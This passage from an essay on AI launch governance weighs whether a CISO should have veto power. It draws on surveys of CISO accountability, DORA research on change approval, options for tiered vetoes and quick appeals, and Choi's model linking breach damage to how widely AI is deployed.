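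A veto can also lead teams to avoid review, as slow approval already does. Teams are probably more likely to do this when they expect arbitrary refusals than when they know which findings will block a launch and can address them in the design.

A product team may stop thinking about security if it expects someone else to catch every flaw. Suppose a team's first design has 100 serious flaws. The team finds 80, and a reviewer catches 70% of the remaining 20, so six get through. If the team relaxes and finds only 50, the same reviewer catches 35 of the other 50, and 15 get through. The reviewer would then report catching 35 flaws instead of 14, which looks like success even though more flaws reach customers.

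The remedy is to make the team do its own security work before the review starts. The reviewer can return a submission that has no threat model or test results, and can refuse to redesign the system for the team. This only reduces the problem, because a team can still write a threat model just to satisfy the reviewer.

### Blame without authority

Many CISOs would add that they are already blamed for AI systems they had no power to stop. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' view that CISOs' authority must match their accountability.

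Surveys support part of the complaint. Erwin (2026), in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, cites research by his employer, Fastly, a cloud company that sells security services. In that research, 73% of organisations held the CISO ultimately accountable for a breach, though "accountable" could mean anything from briefing the board to losing one's job. 43% thought that ownership was clear, and 43% thought it wasn't. The work of managing incidents was shared, with IT operations staff helping at 69% of organisations and cyber security teams at 64%.

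A separate survey by IANS and Artico Search suggests that CISOs at large companies rarely control AI governance. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports the answers of 514 CISOs:

| Company's annual revenue | CISOs surveyed | CISO is mainly accountable for AI governance | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | The CISO |
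| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | The chief information officer, 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | A chief AI officer or head of AI, 22% |

Between 15% and 19% of respondents, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. The 7% at the largest companies is only about five people. Many of these companies have created a new post, and Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports that 65% of large organisations have a head of AI security. According to Hinton's figures, most of those people also hold another leadership job, and it is unclear from the title whether they can stop a launch.

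These surveys asked different companies different questions, so we can't conclude that the CISOs who take the blame are the ones who lack control. But the surveys do undermine the argument that risk owners should decide because they answer for the result, since people in many companies evidently expect the CISO to answer for it.

A company can correct the mismatch by giving the CISO more power or by moving the blame. If it grants a veto and leaves all the blame in place, the CISO in the example will still want to block any launch in which a breach could cost more than $1.5 million, and will now be able to. It seems better to move the blame, so that the CISO answers for the quality of the warning and whoever overrules it answers for the launch. Erwin wants boards to ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with a known risk, and who accepted that risk if the company put off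 acting. *AI Is Turning CISOs Into Business-Risk Translators* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cyber security, also wants CISOs to clarify who owns each risk.

In Fastly's survey, 94% of organisations were changing their policies on CISO liability. Some were giving boards a larger role or defining the CISO's job more clearly, while others focused on legal protection. Legal protection doesn't patch systems, as Erwin points out, but it could improve decisions a little, because a CISO with less to fear from a breach has less reason to block everything.

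### Outside approval in software delivery

The most relevant large surveys concern ordinary software. Many companies require a change advisory board, a group outside the product team, to approve changes before they reach customers. The alternative is peer review, by colleagues of the person who wrote the change. DORA, a research group now part of Google, has published influential comparisons of the two.

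The finding first appeared in Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), which used more than 9,200 responses from December 2013. Teams that needed outside approval delivered software more slowly, and teams that relied on peer review performed better. Outside approval had no effect on how long teams took to recover from failures and a negligible effect on the number of failed changes. Jez Humble, a contributor to the report, summarised the result in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) as a significant effect on throughput with almost no improvement in stability.

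Forsgren, Humble and Kim reached a harsher conclusion in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. The book drew on the surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Outside approval was correlated with slower recovery as well as slower delivery, and it still had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. They call such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

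The figures people now quote most come from DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, which had almost 1,000 respondents. Respondents whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. Those who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be among the best. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals could make failures more likely, because they slow releases down and lead teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches.

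These results are all correlations between people's reports about their own workplaces, and the 2014 sample wasn't random. DORA notes that companies often add approvals after a run of failures, so poor performance may have led to the approvals. Banks and hospitals may also have both stricter approval rules and older, more fragile systems. Because speed counts towards the performance rating, a week's wait for approval lowers a team's rating even if the approval does some good.

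Like revert rates, the surveys measure failures that people notice, such as outages, and can miss hidden security flaws. The research therefore gives a CISO good reason to doubt that outside approval makes software more reliable, but little evidence about whether it prevents breaches. The findings apply to more than trivial changes, since the 2019 question was about significant ones.

Later surveys had similar findings on speed. In Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), by a team separate from DORA, the firms with the most effective change management had more automation and less rigid, less manual approval. Puppet's *2019 State of DevOps Report* (2019) is more useful on security. The five practices it lists as improving security most include having security staff and developers work together on threat models, and having security experts review changes to high-risk parts of the code.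 This supports selective review by specialists, but not necessarily a veto.

DORA's recent work deals mainly with AI coding tools. *Balancing AI tensions* (Baolin and Harvey) reports that the 2025 survey linked greater use of AI to faster delivery and more instability, and that developers spent much of the time they saved checking the results. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that AI tools no longer held up delivery but that stability was still a problem. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted software development* (2026) predicts a temporary dip in productivity at most organisations, partly because of a "verification tax". Google Cloud adds that testing and change approvals often become bottlenecks as people write code faster.

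These newer results are about where work piles up. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 figures as evidence on whether outside approval prevents failures. It allows some outside scrutiny and recommends flagging high-risk changes early for additional checks. It also recommends building security controls into the platform so that nobody has to review them by hand. Advisory boards would advise on decisions that trade time to market against business risk, such as whether to launch the refund agent with a known flaw, instead of examining individual changes.

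### A veto over the riskiest launches only

If most of the danger comes from a few systems, the company can limit the veto to them. Suppose 30 of its 600 launches a year each have a 2% chance of a $20 million breach, and the other 570 each have a 0.1% chance of a $1 million breach. The 30 account for $12 million of expected losses and the rest for $570,000. A veto over one launch in 20 would cover about 95% of the expected losses, and most teams would never encounter it.

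A veto limited to the top risk tier depends on accurate tiering. If ten of the 30 dangerous systems end up in a lower tier, the veto won't cover $4 million of expected losses. Teams also have more reason to understate a system's risk when the top tier brings a veto as well as extra paperwork. Schemes that put nearly every agent with real tools in the top tier, as ARC probably would, in effect create a general veto.

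A high tier doesn't mean that a delay is worthwhile. If a system has a 0.2% chance of causing a $20 million breach, halving that chance saves $20,000 on average, far less than the $150,000 cost of the delay. The tier can determine which launches the CISO may block, but the CISO still needs a specific finding to justify blocking one.

### A block with a quick appeal

Another option is to let the CISO block any launch and let the product team appeal to an executive who must decide within two days. If delay costs $150,000 a month, a two-day wait costs about $10,000. If a breach would cost $10 million, a CISO who wrongly imposed the full month's delay would leave the company $50,000 worse off on average, so a successful appeal would avoid most of that loss.

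Who hears the appeal matters, because a sales director would have the same incentives as the product manager. The chief operating officer, who is held responsible for both delays and breaches, is a better choice. Ryan Whelan, an Accenture consultant interviewed in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026), would give one fully empowered executive responsibility for AI risk, so that a company discusses the risk and the business benefits together. That executive could also hear appeals, provided the job involves more than preventing harm.

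For the appeal, each side could write down its estimates of the chance of a breach, how much a delay would reduce that chance, and what the breach and the delay would each cost. If the executive doesn't answer in time, the block should stand. Otherwise an executive could let a dangerous system launch by not replying, and nobody would have signed off on it.

Two days may be too short to understand a complicated flaw, and an executive who grants nearly every appeal makes the block advisory again. The chief operating officer can weigh harms to the company against each other but has no more right than the head of customer service to risk exposing customers' addresses. The retailer therefore has a good reason to make the CISO's refusal final when a flaw could harm people outside the company.

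### Limiting the damage instead

On the Friday before the refund agent's launch, the reviewer and the head of customer service have a third choice. The account takeover depends on the agent's permission to change email addresses, so the team could remove that permission, launch on Monday with the rest, and let employees handle address changes until the fix is ready.

The same approach can settle the larger company's dispute. If the company cuts the possible damage from $20 million to $10 million by restricting the data the agent can read, launching now becomes the better choice. If it cuts the damage to below $1.5 million, even the CISO who feels only a tenth of the cost of delay will agree. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, reports that CISOs are already introducing guardrails for agents with too many privileges.

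Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, an April paper from the University at Albany, gives this idea a mathematical form. A company chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on defending it (*d*). Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α ÷ (α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the company is organised to use AI, and λ is how damaging a breach would be, given the company's access limits and the separation between its systems. The first two terms are the benefit of deployment minus coordination costs, which grow as deployment widens. The third is the expected loss from a breach, with the chance of a breach in square brackets and the damage after it. The last is spending on defence.

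The damage grows with θ because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems broader access to data and tools before they have learned to contain them. If λθ is greater than 1, the company's best spending on defence brings the chance of a breach to 1 ÷ √(λθ), and its best level of deployment is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Better AI raises θ, which favours deployment, but it also raises the security burden that the formula subtracts. While θ is smaller than λ, the burden grows faster, so a company does best to deploy less as AI improves. Choi calls this the deployment paradox, and it never arises if λ is 1 or less.

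The table shows the best level of deployment when μ is 2. Choi based the two values of λ on IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a breach in retail and healthcare. (Where λθ is 1 or less, the company spends nothing on defending its AI, and the best level is μ + θ(1 − λ).)

| Capability (θ) | Less damaging breaches (λ = 0.71) | More damaging breaches (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
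| 1 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 1.68 |

When capability is 2, reducing λ from 2 to 0.71 raises the best level of deployment from 1.00 to 2.62. With no risk of a breach, the best level would be 4. Both companies in the table already spend the best amount on defence, so the gain comes entirely from making breaches less damaging. A CISO can use this to argue that narrower permissions will let the company deploy more.

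Choi also considers an example, based on financial services, in which outsiders lose as much from a breach as the company does. The company would choose a deployment level of 1.84. By Choi's formulas, somebody who cared about everyone's losses and controlled both deployment and defence would choose about 0.53. A regulator who could only cap deployment would have to set the cap at 0.26, because the company would still spend too little on defence. Choi therefore regards caps as a second-best policy. By analogy, a CISO who can refuse launches but can't change an agent's permissions has to refuse more launches than one who can do both.

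The numbers only illustrate the model, which covers a single period and leaves out attackers who adapt and AI that helps with defence. The paradox also depends on access growing with capability. If a company upgrades the refund agent's model and leaves its permissions alone, the company simply benefits from the better model. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than they needed, so many companies could reduce the damage without giving up anything useful. But no dataset records how much authority companies give AI systems as the systems become more capable, so nobody knows how many companies the paradox affects.
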